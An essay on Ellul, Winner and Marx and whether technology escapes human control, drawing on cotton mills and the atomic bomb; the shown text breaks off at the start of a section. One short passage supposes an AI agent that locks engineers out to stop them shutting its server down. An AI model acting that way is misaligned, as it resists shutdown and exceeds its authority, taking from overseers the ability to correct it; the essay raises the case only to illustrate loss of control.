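# Ellul, Winner and Marx on whether technology is out of control, and what their dispute says about AI

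## Ellul, Winner and the Marxists: who they were and what they disagree about

Autonomous technology is the claim that technology develops by its own requirements and escapes human direction. The French sociologist and historian of law Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) gave the claim its best-known form in *La Technique* (1954), translated into English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) used the phrase as a general label for all claims that technology has escaped human control, and asked how much truth they contain. Karl Marx (1818–1883) and his followers had already offered a rival account, in which machines seem to rule workers but actually serve the class that owns the machines.

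The question is whether, when technology harms people, nobody controls it or somebody controls it for their own benefit. The remedy depends on the answer. If an owning class is in control, taking its machines away ought to change how the machines affect people, but if nobody is, the same harms will continue under new owners.

### Three answers

Suppose the managers of a warehouse give every worker a scanner that times each trip to the shelves. The workers walk faster, get hurt more often and no longer stop to talk.

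In Ellul's view, nobody steered here in any sense that matters. The managers took the most efficient method available, and their successors or a workers' state would have taken it too. Parts of Winner's work support a looser version he calls technological drift, in which many separate innovations add up to a result that nobody chose.

A Marxist who holds the class-power view answers that the owners were in control. They bought the scanners because scanners let them make the staff work harder and keep the gain. On this view, the owners would have rejected an equally productive system that let the workers set the pace.

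Other Marxists take a position between these two. The owner may dislike the scanners as much as anyone, but a rival who uses them can undersell him, so he buys them or closes. This is called impersonal domination, meaning that competition and the need for profit compel capitalists as well as workers. Owners still give the orders and take the profits, but some orders would put them out of business.

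Inside a private firm, it is hard to tell impersonal domination from Ellul's thesis, because on either account the manager will say he had no choice. But Ellul expects the scanners even where firms do not compete for profit, while a believer in impersonal domination expects that people there could decide whether to keep them. Evidence for the class-power view would be that managers knew of a workable alternative and refused it because it weakened their hold on the staff. So it helps to ask in each case who decided, whether there was an alternative, and whether a change of owners would have mattered.

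Marx's distinction between the forces and relations of production makes the disagreement more exact. The forces of production are the tools, machines, energy, skill and labour with which a society produces. In the warehouse, these are the shelving, the scanners, the electricity and the workers' knowledge of the aisles. The relations of production are who owns, who commands and who works. Here, a company owns the building, a manager sets the pace, and the rest work for wages. On the class-power view, new relations can put much the same forces to better use. Ellul doubted this because he thought the methods require the same discipline whoever is in charge.

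### Ellul: a reader of Marx who stopped blaming capital

Ellul grew up poor in Bordeaux, with a father who was often out of work. In 1930, as a law student, he learned about Marx's ideas in courses on political economy and borrowed *Capital* from the library, according to the biographical chapter of *Technique and Control*. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* quotes his recollection of reading the book: "At last I knew why my father was out of work." The socialists and communists he later met disappointed him because few knew Marx well and many seemed to want a party career. He stayed on the edge of the movement until Stalin's show trials of the mid-1930s, and then broke with it.

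By then he was also a Christian. He had converted suddenly in 1932 and joined the Reformed Church, and for the rest of his life he refused to give up either Marx or the Bible, although he thought they contradicted each other at several points. In 1940 the Vichy government dismissed him from his university post. He took up farming, joined the Resistance, and hoped liberation would bring the kind of socialism Pierre-Joseph Proudhon had advocated, with federations of cooperatives in place of a strong state. Instead Charles de Gaulle and the old parties came back. Ellul left politics in 1947, convinced that elected politicians were powerless against their own administrations. That experience may help explain why he came to think that nobody was in control.

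Ellul remained engaged with Marx. He taught at Bordeaux until 1980 and lectured there on the thought of Marx and his successors, as Jerónimo, Garcia and Mitcham note in *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century*. But he complained that Marx had described the nineteenth century. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book based on Canadian radio interviews, Ellul (2004) credits his friend Bernard Charbonneau, a geography teacher, with seeing as early as 1934 that technique had become the decisive factor in modern life. Ellul was struck by how alike the Soviet and American systems were. He said their factories were "exactly the same thing", and so were the cars they made. He therefore thought technique could explain the twentieth century as capital had explained the nineteenth for Marx. He accepted that capitalism still existed but claimed that power no longer came from it.

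The comparison is weak evidence, and Ellul himself called it elementary. Two factories may share a design because no other was as efficient, because one country copied the other, or because managers in both wanted obedient workers.

Ellul uses "technique" to mean more than machinery. It covers all methods that people arrive at rationally and aim at efficiency, in every field of activity. The New Atlantis gives the example of school testing, which need not involve machines. Once a state has set up standardised tests, teachers, officials and publishers all work on raising the scores and no longer consider what an education is for. Ellul also listed the characteristics of technique, and autonomy drew most of the criticism.

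Ellul's definition of technique is broad, and one of his early American critics, a sociologist, complained that nobody could falsify the thesis because it was largely true by definition. The complaint has some merit. If technique means whatever methods are efficient, we learn little from finding it wherever people have become more efficient. But Ellul also claims that people had no real choice in the matter. That claim could be false, and we can settle it only by examining particular cases.

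One such case comes from Ellul's own life. From 1968 he campaigned against the development of the Aquitaine coast for mass tourism. He later said that he had been attacking the three things he most despised: bureaucracy, capitalism and technique, or rather the "technicists" who wanted to govern by it. He also said that officials and owners of capital had used "the argument of technique" to push through projects that were unnecessary and often technically bad. His account strongly supports the Marxist view, because it describes identifiable people with interests who steered the development and said that necessity had left them no choice. The episode looks like a problem for Ellul's theory, although he did not treat it as one.

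### France ignored the book, America argued with it

According to Teusch's *Wer war Jacques Ellul?* (2021), Ellul finished the manuscript of *La Technique* in 1950, and several publishers refused it before a well-connected friend, the political scientist Maurice Duverger, helped him place it. French readers, occupied with Jean-Paul Sartre and Albert Camus, took little notice. In his chapter on the book's reception in the volume by Jerónimo and colleagues, the philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham counts ten reviews, most of them in Protestant periodicals. The book's American translator, John Wilkinson, said he could find only one, in London. Mitcham's figure is more trustworthy because it rests on a published bibliography.

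The book was translated into English after the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it in California in 1959. The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research institute in Santa Barbara, supported the translation, Alfred Knopf published it, and the sociologist Robert Merton wrote a foreword. Most reviewers were still hostile or lukewarm. Christopher Lasch, a historian on the left, criticized Ellul's work as technological determinism. Critics use this term for the belief that a society's technology fixes its other arrangements and that technical change is the main cause of social change. Harvard's Program on Technology and Society, funded by a $10 million IBM grant, was no more favorable.

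Mitcham points to two groups of backers to explain why the book lasted. The Santa Barbara center kept promoting it through the 1960s with articles, pamphlets and a symposium. Left-wing Protestants around the journal *Katallagete*, at Berea College in Kentucky, took Ellul up as a Christian critic of American society. Neither group was Marxist, and Ellul's American readers did not come to him mainly through an argument about capital.

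### Winner: Berkeley, the machine and its owners

Langdon Winner studied political theory at the University of California at Berkeley in the 1960s. His teachers included Sheldon Wolin, a theorist of democracy who read the manuscript of *Autonomous Technology* in its earliest stages. In the book's preface, Winner dates his interest in the subject to a speech he heard on the steps of Sproul Hall in December 1964. He does not name the speaker, Mario Savio of the Free Speech Movement, the student campaign for the right to political activity on campus. Savio told the crowd that there comes a time when the operation of the machine is so odious that people must put their bodies on the gears and make it stop.

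After the line about the gears, which is the part people usually remember, Savio said that the protesters must send a message "to the people who run it, to the people who own it". His speech contains both Ellul's picture of a machine that grinds on and Marx's picture of owners who could switch it off. Winner spent much of the following decade on how the two pictures relate.

Winner, who did not start out as Ellul's disciple, calls the idea of autonomous technology "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asks why so many level-headed people hold it. He also sees that it can be a convenient excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used runaway technology to partly excuse the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse but finds it remarkable that Speer's readers accepted it so willingly. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, objected that men may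 be captives "but only of other men", and that talk of a Frankenstein weapons system hides the decision-makers whom citizens might hope to restrain. Winner grants that such criticism makes a great deal of sense and that his own approach is one-sided. He defends it by arguing that the more obvious ways of talking about politics leave out some important questions, and that it is useful to look at the strange idea first in its boldest form.

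Winner (2016) described himself as "radicalized in Berkeley" in *Radical Upheavals in the Sixties and Since*, a talk he gave there half a century after graduating. He had been an anti-war demonstrator and, in the summer of 1967, an intern in the Pentagon's office of army information, where he read Ellul's *The Political Illusion* and wrote "Ellul is far out!" in the margin. He said Ellul's *The Technological Society* had led him from conventional political theory to a lifetime's work on technology.

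### How far "left" fits each man

Teusch retells a story that, soon after the translation came out, someone asked Wilkinson what he was thinking when he made a French right-winger the darling of the American left. Both the claim that Ellul was right-wing and the claim that the American left embraced him are doubtful.

Teusch accepts that the book influenced the counterculture and the student protests. Winner's recollections are more guarded, at least about *The Political Illusion*. The student radicals of the 1960s New Left preferred C. Wright Mills, Herbert Marcuse and Paul Goodman. Ellul offered them no programme, and he suggested that some of their favourite methods, such as staging protests for television, strengthened the powers they opposed. Winner thinks Ellul had more in common with the hippies.

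Ellul's constant attacks on the French left help explain why he was called a "right-winger". A Kirkus reviewer of his *A Critique of the New Commonplaces* found in him a "profound hatred of neo-Marxist casuistry". Conservatives also welcomed his work. In Germany, the sociologist Helmut Schelsky built a theory of the technical state on it and gradually lost sight of Ellul's criticism. Ellul's own explanation for his attacks was that practically every French intellectual was a Marxist, so anyone who wanted to be faithful to Marx but different from them had to say so loudly. Teusch adds that Ellul attacked the left because he felt close to it and had given up on the right altogether.

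His stated politics support this. In *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988), excerpted in Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023), he describes anarchy as conscientious objection to everything that makes up "our capitalist (or degenerate socialist)" society. Teusch places him nearest to libertarian socialism, which seems about right. Ellul stood well to the left on who ought to hold power. He disagreed with Marxists about the cause of the problem, and he thought parties of both the left and the right would keep technique in control.

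Winner is easier to place on the left, though he is not a Marxist. In 1977 he complained that radical, conservative and liberal assumptions had all got in the way of thinking about technology. By 2016 he was speaking warmly of Occupy Wall Street and Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign. He was also blaming "self-interested elites in Wall Street, Washington and Silicon Valley" for the promise that innovation automatically improves life, language that implies somebody is steering technology. The dispute over autonomous technology is therefore largely among people who all dislike capitalism but disagree about how much of the harm it explains.

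### Two meanings of "out of control"

When Ellul and Winner write that technology is out of control, they mean systemic loss of control, a society's inability to direct its technical development even if each machine works as designed. For example, every car in a town may run perfectly, but the shops may still end up on the ring road, where people can't reach them on foot, even though nobody voted for that.

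Loss of control of an AI system is different because a particular system pursues ends that its makers did not intend and cannot correct. For example, a company might give a software agent the job of keeping a server running. If the agent detects that engineers shut the server down for repairs, it might lock them out.

Either can happen without the other. Perfectly obedient AI systems might spread through offices and armies faster than any government could decide whether it wanted them there. A laboratory might also lose control of one system in a country that otherwise governed its machines well.

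Critics confused Ellul's thesis with the idea that machines have wills of their own long before AI agents existed. The political theorist George Kateb, whom Winner quotes, scoffed at the idea that machines would develop "a volition of their own" and make servants of their makers. Ellul's thesis does not require this. In his account, people still design, buy and operate the machines at every step, and they keep choosing whatever is most efficient.

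## The automatic cotton mill: Marx on machines and their masters

Marx based much of his account of machinery on the English cotton mill, where by the 1830s a machine called the self-acting mule could spin yarn with little help from the person minding it. He thought employers had wanted it as a weapon against their workers. If he was right, employers controlled the mill, even though it looked like a machine that ran itself and its workers.

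### What the self-acting mule did

A spinning mule turns loose strands of cotton into yarn. Hundreds of spindles stand on a carriage that rolls out from a fixed frame, stretching and twisting the strands as it goes. The carriage then stops, and the new yarn must be wound onto the spindles before the next run. On the older mule, steam or water powered the stretching and twisting, but the spinner wound the yarn himself. He turned the spindles back a little to free the yarn, guided it with a wire, and pushed the carriage back while controlling the speed of the spindles by hand. If he misjudged the speed, threads snapped or the yarn wound badly. The job took strength and long practice, and most spinners were grown men. Younger workers called piecers worked under them and joined the broken threads.

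The self-acting mule wound the yarn and brought the carriage back by itself. O'Brien (2019), in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry*, dates it to 1825, when the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts patented his first version. Some mills still used the older machine four decades later. Marx mentions in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that mills spinning fine yarn still needed a workman to help run the carriage in.

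Employers had an obvious reason to want the machine. A few skilled spinners could stop a mill by walking out, because the other departments had nothing to do without yarn, and the spinners knew it. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the factory districts and published *The Philosophy of Manufactures* in 1835, wrote that mill owners from the towns east of Manchester went to Roberts's firm during a strike and asked for a mule that could work without a spinner.

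Ure approved, and thought manufacturers should use science to reduce their workers' task to watchfulness and dexterity, which young people soon learn. In an excerpt published by History of Information, he praises Anthony Strutt, who ran the engineering side of the cotton factories at Belper and Milford, for refusing to employ any man who had learned his craft through a regular apprenticeship. He also praised the self-acting mule, a spinning machine he called "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes", and expected mills that used it to discharge most of the men and keep the adolescents and children.

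### What Marx took from Ure

Marx called Ure the Pindar of the automatic factory, after the Greek poet who wrote odes to winning athletes. Ure was useful to Marx because he supported the employers and openly said what Marx wanted to prove.

Marx noticed that Ure had described the factory in two ways that do not match. In one description, many kinds of workers are in charge, cooperating to tend a system of machines with skill. In the other, the factory is "a vast automaton" of mechanical and intellectual parts, with the workers among them, all subordinate to a self-regulating force. Marx thought the first description could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, while the second applied to the use of machinery by capital.

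Most of his argument depends on that distinction. He agreed that the mill treated people as components. He wrote that a craftsman uses a tool, but in the factory the machine uses the worker, who becomes the "living appendage" of a lifeless mechanism. Workers had to learn from childhood to move in time with it. Since the motion came from the machinery, owners could replace workers at any time without stopping the mill. But Marx thought all this resulted from how capital used machines and would not happen in every society that had them.

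Capitalists used machines to produce surplus-value, which is the value that workers add beyond the value of their own wages. Suppose a spinner works twelve hours and in six of them adds as much value as his wages are worth. The value he adds in the other six goes to his employer. If machinery makes food and clothing cheaper, five hours may be enough to cover his wages, and the employer gets seven, while the spinner still works twelve. Marx therefore saw no paradox in labour-saving machines having failed to shorten the working day.

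Machines also helped employers win disputes with workers. Marx thought one could write quite a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts, and he considered the self-acting mule the most important of them. He cites the engineer James Nasmyth, inventor of the steam hammer, who told a commission on trade unions that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 he had brought in self-acting machine tools that a boy could supervise. Nasmyth said he had cut the number of grown men from 1,500 to 750 and that his profits had risen considerably.

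Nasmyth's evidence fits the class-power view, since he made the decision knowingly and gained from it. It is less clear that he wanted the machines because they weakened the strikers. They were also cheaper, and an employer with a docile workforce might have bought them too. Ure's testimony is weak because he was writing propaganda for the factory system, which gave him good reason to tell workers that strikes would only bring in machines to replace them. Marx noticed that Ure says elsewhere in the book that the factory system would have developed even faster without the strikes. At most one of those claims can be generally true, and Marx enjoyed the contradiction but kept using the claim that supported his argument.

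Marx blamed the way capital used machines, not the machines themselves. He said workers needed time and experience to learn to direct their attacks accordingly. He complained that economists treated any criticism of the capitalist use of machines as an attack on machines. He compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife had cut the throat and asking whether they meant to abolish knives. Marx wrote that machinery considered alone shortens working hours and lightens work, but does the opposite in the service of capital.

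This sounds like the familiar view that technology is a neutral tool. Marx's position is less simple, as his notebooks show.

### Alienation and the "Fragment on Machines"

Marx was thinking about products that rule their producers long before he studied cotton mills. In the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts* of 1844, he argued that people develop their abilities by working freely on the world around them. Under capitalism, he wrote, workers put their lives into what they make, but the product belongs to someone else. As they produce more, they become poorer, and the world of objects that stands over them grows. Marx called this alienation and compared it to religion, in which people credit God with powers they have taken from themselves.

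Marx applied this idea to automatic machinery in his notebooks of 1857–58, later published as the *Grundrisse*. The passage now known as the "Fragment on Machines" begins by distinguishing a tool from a machine. A worker uses a tool with his own skill, as a violinist plays a violin. An automatic machine, Marx wrote, "is itself the virtuoso", and the worker watches over it and guards against interruptions. The worker does not know the science that makes the machine work, and it acts on him through the machine as a power that belongs to somebody else.

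Some of this resembles Ellul's view. Marx says that the development of tools into machinery is no accident, because capital reshaped the inherited tools into a form that suits it. If so, a socialist society that took over the mills would also take over machines that capital had shaped. Yet a few pages later he insists that machinery is not in itself capital. It would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if people stopped using it as money. He adds that capitalism is not necessarily the best social arrangement for using machinery. He does not explain how much of the machine would have to change under socialism. Later Marxists disagreed about this, and some searched the records of individual firms for machines that managers had designed with control in mind.

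In the second half of the Fragment, Marx predicts that as science does more of the work, the human being will become a "watchman and regulator" of production (*Grundrisse*, 1973 English edition). He concludes that labour time "ceases and must cease" to be the measure of wealth, in a passage reproduced on For Work / Against Work's theme page *Fragment on Machines*. This is a problem for capital, which presses labour time to a minimum while still depending on it as the measure of wealth. Marx says capital reduces necessary labour "quite unintentionally", and that the reduction would benefit everyone once workers were free. So even in his account, the owners do not control what their machines lead to.

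Scholars disagree about how far to rely on the Fragment. Heinrich, in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, treats it as a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* connects the Fragment's most famous phrase, "general intellect", with the British campaign for popular education in the 1820s, when a London magazine was already using the same words. The Fragment comes from notebooks that Marx did not publish, so where it conflicts with *Capital*, it seems safer to follow *Capital*.

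### Winner: is there still a man inside the machine?

In the opening chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner places Marx among novelists and poets who imagined machines coming to life. He quotes the passages in *Capital* about the mechanical monster whose body fills whole factories, and argues that they grow out of Marx's theory of alienation and are more than colourful writing. He concludes that Marx formulated "what amounts to the first coherent theory of autonomous technology". Winner thinks a sentence from *The German Ideology*, which Marx wrote with Friedrich Engels in the mid-1840s, sums up the problem. It describes how what we ourselves produce hardens into a power above us that grows out of our control and ruins our calculations.

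Winner then takes much of this back. In Marx's work as a whole, he says, the theory is "merely an interlude" in a larger argument about class, profit and accumulation. Marx uses the monster to show how little power workers have over their daily lives, but he thinks mastery over technology has moved to the capitalist class, not disappeared. Straight after the passages on the lifeless mechanism, *Capital* introduces the "master", in whose brain the machinery and his monopoly of it are inseparable. Marx has such a master tell his workers that their work takes a low kind of skill that anyone can learn with six months' training. Marx makes the same point more generally in the 1844 manuscripts, where he argues that if the product confronts the worker as an alien power, it must belong to another man.

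Winner compares this with the story of a chess-playing automaton that toured America in the 1830s. Edgar Allan Poe watched it and correctly deduced that a man was hiding inside. Marx likewise looks inside the factory and finds the capitalist. But Winner asks whether the capitalist is still needed. Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, whose analyses in many ways follow Marx's, think the exploiting master is no longer crucial. An elite can have privileges without being in control. It may only have "a comfortable seat for the ride", and any other group in its place would have to follow the same course. Winner says that if Poe were investigating today, he would probably find nobody inside, because a human being would only get in the way.

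The question is useful because people on the left often treat evidence that somebody profits from a technology as evidence that he directs it. A mill owner could make a fortune from self-acting mules without having had any real choice about buying them. But Winner's image of a comfortable seat can also mislead, by understating the owners' influence. If Ure's story is right, the owners went to Roberts's workshop during a strike and asked for a new machine, so they influenced what engineers invented as well as collecting the profits.

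Winner's reading of Marx is fair to the machinery chapter but less fair to Marx as a whole, and even the quotations Winner chose do not all support it. In the 1844 passage, Marx insists that another man is behind the alien power. But the sentence from *The German Ideology* mentions no master. It refers to what "we ourselves produce" and to "our control", without exempting the capitalist.

### The owner who has no choice

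In the preface to *Capital*, Marx says he deals with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories", and he declines to hold the individual capitalist responsible for the relations that have made him what he is. In the chapter on the working day, he says that competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on every capitalist as "external coercive laws", so the good or bad will of the individual owner makes little difference.

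Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an hour's work in an ordinary mill produces 10 pounds of yarn, and that one owner installs better spinning mules and gets 15. Leaving aside the cost of cotton and machinery, each pound now takes him two-thirds of the usual labour. He can sell a little below the market price and still make an unusual profit. The other owners lose customers, so they buy the same mules or close. Once they have all done so, the price falls, and an hour's work brings in only what it did when it produced 10 pounds. The extra profit is gone, but nobody can go back to the old machines, and the next improvement will start the process again.

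Marx's figures for the cotton industry in the 1860s show what this impersonal domination could do to owners. The American Civil War cut off much of the supply of raw cotton, and mills responded by rapidly improving their machinery. Between 1861 and 1868, the number of cotton factories in the United Kingdom fell from 2,887 to 2,549, while the number of spindles rose by about 1.6 million and the number of workers fell by 50,505. Marx concludes that fewer capitalists now owned more productive machinery. The workers suffered most, but if the owners as a class had simply been in control, they presumably would not have chosen to lose 338 factories. The cotton shortage makes it hard to tell how many of the closures were due to the new machines.

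The historian Moishe Postone based his reading of Marx on this side of the theory in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). He thought most Marxists had misunderstood capitalism as class exploitation through private property and the market. The deeper problem, he argued, is that people in capitalist society depend on one another through labour that counts only as a quantity of time. This creates pressures that no person or group directs and that bind owners as well as workers. He compared the result to a treadmill. Once all the mills produce 15 pounds of yarn an hour, an hour of labour produces more goods but no more value than before, so the pressure to raise productivity continues. The blog post *Capital itself is the moving contradiction* points out that Postone twice quotes in full the Fragment's sentence about reducing labour time while keeping it as the measure of wealth. In Postone's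 reading, nationalising the mills would not be enough, because a state that owned everything but still organised life around wage labour and the growth of value would leave these pressures in place.

Postone's claim that abstract time rules everyone can obscure the difference between a mill owner under pressure to buy new spinning mules and a child who crawls under them. The Danish philosopher Søren Mau tries to avoid this in *Mute Compulsion* (2023), whose title comes from Marx's phrase for the force that economic relations exert without anyone having to use violence. Mau distinguishes workers' dependence on capitalists, without whom they can't get what they need to live, from the competition within each class. Competition puts pressure on capitalists, and they pass it on to workers, who are much less able to refuse. This account seems closer to what happened in the mills than one in which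 owners were in full control or one in which everyone suffered alike.

This strand brings Marx much closer to Ellul than Winner's contrast suggests. Postone would even agree with Ellul that changing who legally owns the factory might not help. Marx and Ellul still disagree about the cause, which Ellul locates in the pull of the most efficient method and Marx in the threat of ruin.

These causes can produce different results. The *Grundrisse* says that capital employs machinery only so far as it lets the worker spend more of his time working for capital. Where wages are very low, an owner may therefore leave a labour-saving machine unused because workers are cheaper. Ellul's thesis suggests that people would adopt the machine anyway, unless he counts low wages as part of what makes a method efficient. If he does, the unused machine fits both accounts. The mills that went on spinning fine yarn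 with the older mules don't settle the matter, since the self-acting mule may have done that job badly.

Competition also leaves room for a remedy that a strict reading of Ellul does not. One owner could not safely cut the working day on his own, but Parliament could cut it for all of them, and around 1850 the Factory Acts brought the day in the textile mills down from twelve hours to ten. Marx reports that the industry then grew faster than before, and that owners made up for the lost hours by running the machines harder. Between 1839 and 1862 the speed of a mule spindle rose from 5,000 to 6,000 turns a minute. A member of Parliament said in 1863 that a weaver who used to mind two looms with two helpers now minded three with none. The law had made an important change without changing the owners, who found another way to get more out of the workers. Marx expected that Parliament would soon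 have to shorten the day again.

Governments had sometimes gone further and stopped a machine altogether. Marx tells the story of the ribbon loom, which let an inexperienced boy weave many ribbons at once by moving a rod back and forth. According to one old account, the mayor of Danzig had its inventor secretly killed in the sixteenth century because he feared it would put people out of work. Leyden banned the loom after riots, an imperial edict of 1685 forbade it throughout Germany, and Saxony did not openly permit it until 1765. For most of a century, then, German authorities tried to hold back an efficient machine, with some success, which is evidence against the claim that people cannot do so. But a ban in one country is hard to keep up when its neighbours are selling cheaper ribbons. The Dutch had allowed the loom under conditions in 1661, and the Germans eventually gave way.

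### Did the mule break the spinners?

Marx bases his case that the self-acting mule was a weapon on what employers and their friends said about it. His statistics cannot show whether the weapon worked, because they give the number of people the cotton factories employed but not the number of men who lost the spinner's job to children.

In *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979), a study of the self-acting mule in Lancashire, the economic historian William Lazonick found that Ure's forecast, which Marx had repeated, was wrong. Adult men kept the job of spinner, now called "minder", and each typically ran a pair of self-acting mules with two piecers under him. By the end of the century, the minders had one of the strongest unions in Britain and were among the country's best-paid manual workers.

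Lazonick's explanation is mainly about who managed the workers, rather than what the machine could do by itself. The new mule needed much less of the rare manual skill that the old one had required, but somebody still had to recruit the piecers, train them and keep them at work through a long day. The spinners had always done this, and employers found it convenient to let them go on. The mill paid the minder by the amount of yarn he produced, and he paid his piecers a fixed wage out of his earnings, so he had a strong interest in driving them hard. The owners got supervision without hiring more overseers, and the minders kept a position from which they could organise. In time their unions negotiated detailed lists of piece rates that made it difficult for a single mill to cut wages.

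It is hard to say how much of this the men won and how much the employers conceded because it suited them. Historians disagree about how strong and continuous the spinners' unions were before 1850, when many mills were already using the new machines. If the unions were weak, the employers' convenience must explain more of the minders' survival in the early decades. The minders' survival was also not a victory for everyone in the spinning room, since the piecers did much of the work for a small part of the pay, and many grew to adulthood waiting for a minder's place.

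These findings count against Marx's confidence that capital can use science to make workers docile, but they do not refute the claim that employers wanted the machine for that purpose. Some employers apparently did, but they failed because running a mill with it still required workers whose cooperation they had to buy. Someone who holds the class-power view can accept this if they give up the idea that owners foresee and control the results of what they introduce.

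Ellul's thesis does not explain the case any better. If the technique had dictated how people worked with it, Lancashire should have ended up with the cheap, young and interchangeable workforce that Ure described, or at least with whatever arrangement was most efficient. Instead, the mills inherited an arrangement from the older mule, and bargaining preserved it. American managers, who generally had more control over the workplace, moved much sooner to ring spinning, a different process that women with less training could run. Differences in wages and in the kind of yarn each country sold also influenced that choice, so power in the workplace cannot explain all of it. Still, the two industries chose differently even though they had much the same technical options.

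## The atomic bomb: Ellul on technique following its own logic

Ellul thought that once people know the most efficient way to do something, they will do it that way, regardless of who governs them or owns the equipment. The atomic bomb is a good test of this idea because nobody could have built one without a government deciding to pay for it. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) nevertheless treated the bomb as a stage that atomic research had to go through. In a passage he added for a later edition, he quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the bomb from May 1960: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Ellul called this a master phrase for all technical development.

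Soustelle had been the minister responsible for atomic energy until a few days before France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard had ordered preparations for the test in 1958, and de Gaulle confirmed the order. So Soustelle may have been describing the situation accurately, or he may have been making the same excuse as the officials on the Aquitaine coast, who told Ellul that their projects were technically necessary. Ellul believed him because he had a theory of why the possible becomes necessary.

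### The one best way

P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes Ellul's definition of technique, which requires methods to have "absolute efficiency" for a given stage of development. People have always had methods. Someone picking fruit climbs the tree quickly and leaves the unripe fruit, and a swordsmith in what is now Botswana shaped his blades well without calculating anything. Ellul calls these technical operations. He thinks it is modern to compare all the available methods, keep the most efficient and then look for other activities to treat in the same way. He calls this search for "the one best means in every field" the technical phenomenon. His examples include shaving, the Normandy landings and the cremation of thousands of deportees.

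Ellul asks why technique developed slowly for centuries and then very fast from about 1750. He admits he cannot explain the first burst of inventions, but he lists five conditions that came together then. Europeans had been accumulating tools and experiments since about the year 1000. The population was growing, which created needs, buyers and workers. The economy was stable enough to give inventors definite problems to work on and flexible enough to absorb their solutions.

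The fourth condition, which Ellul thought was possibly the most decisive, was that society had become easy to reshape. Religious and social taboos had weakened, and so had the guilds, village communities and close families that used to protect people from economic pressure. The French Revolution attacked such groups in the name of individual rights. In England, landowners had already enclosed the commons and driven many peasants off the land. Ellul argues that only people without such protection would have put up with the new factories and slums.

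The fifth condition was that whole societies came to want technical progress. The state wanted it for power and the bourgeoisie for profit. James Watt was ruined until the businessman Matthew Boulton saw that Watt's steam engine could make money. Workers resisted longer, and some were still demanding that machinery be suppressed in 1848. Ellul gives Marx much of the credit for changing their minds, because Marx taught them to blame their masters rather than the machines. Cheaper goods and shorter hours also helped to persuade them.

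Capitalists therefore play a large part in Ellul's history. "Technical progress is a function of bourgeois money," he writes, and he says the bourgeoisie took up technique solely because it paid. Yet in the opening pages of the same book he writes, "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did." Both statements can be true only if capitalists helped to start technical progress and it no longer depends on them. Ellul seems to believe this, but he mostly just asserts it.

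### Six characteristics

Ellul uses "automatism" to mean that people do not really choose between methods once they can measure the results. In his view, the better method wins just as four is greater than three, whatever anyone thinks about it. The American bomb project partly supports him. In 1942 the choice of how to make the explosive material was still open to argument. The project's managers could not tell which method would work best, so they paid for several at once. After the war, one method of enriching uranium had proved cheaper, which left little to argue about, and they shut down most of the equipment for another.

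Automatism also drives out people who use other methods. Ellul thinks a government that relies on tradition or moral appeals will lose to one that uses technique. He quotes Hitler's remark that the only answer to poison gas is poison gas. Many of the physicists who urged the Americans to build a bomb reasoned the same way, because they feared Germany would build one first.

Ellul uses the term "self-augmentation" for the way techniques multiply by combining with one another. The internal combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible, and each raised new problems for engineers to solve. He states two laws, that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible and that it tends to grow geometrically. He argues that individual genius matters less and less, because anyone with up-to-date training can take the next step. He points out that in 1939 researchers in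 Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached almost the same point in atomic research. War and shortages of materials then determined who finished first.

Winner compares this with cases collected by the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, in which two or more people invented the same thing at about the same time. Kroeber thought that if Alexander Graham Bell had not produced the telephone in 1876, Elisha Gray or somebody else would have within a year or two. Winner reduces Ellul's argument to three conditions. People everywhere must be willing to seek and use innovations, organisations in every technical field must be working on them, and there must be existing techniques to combine. This version is easier to test than Ellul's because any of the three conditions could fail.

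Winner also thinks Ellul gets facts wrong when he treats science and technique as the same thing, describes knowledge as growing in a straight line, and neglects the difference between inventing something and bringing it into general use. That difference matters for the bomb, because physicists in many countries knew by early 1939 that a uranium nucleus could be split, but only one country had a bomb in 1945.

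Ellul's third characteristic of technique is monism. He claims that all techniques form a single whole, so people cannot keep the good ones and reject the bad. He ridicules the hope of having atomic power without the bomb. A bomb was by far the simplest use of atomic energy, he says, and anyone who wanted an atomic engine had to solve all the problems of the bomb and several more. He accepts that the state was the deciding factor in atomic research and that war turned it towards a weapon. But without the war, he argues, the state would not have spent so much, and the peaceful research would have stopped too.

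In Ellul's account, techniques form a chain in which each solution creates the next problem. His best example comes from the textile industry. The flying shuttle let weavers work faster, so they ran short of yarn. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, which gave Edmund Cartwright a reason to build a power loom. One technique can also require others from very different fields. To make an atomic bomb, the Americans also had to build towns for the workers, check their backgrounds and keep a whole industry secret.

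Universalism means that technique spreads to every country and into every part of life. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. Of these states, only the Soviet Union had abolished private capital.

The last characteristic is autonomy. Ellul argues that people cannot make technique obey an outside moral, political or economic standard without making it less efficient, and then it is no longer technique. He says that even a moral conversion of the technicians would make no difference, because at best they would stop being good technicians. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project in late 1944, after learning that the Germans were not close to a bomb, and the project carried on without him. We can't tell from this what would have happened if hundreds had refused, or if the president had.

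### The physicists who said they had no choice

Winner reasons that if technique advances by itself, some of the people involved should have noticed. He finds three who said they had.

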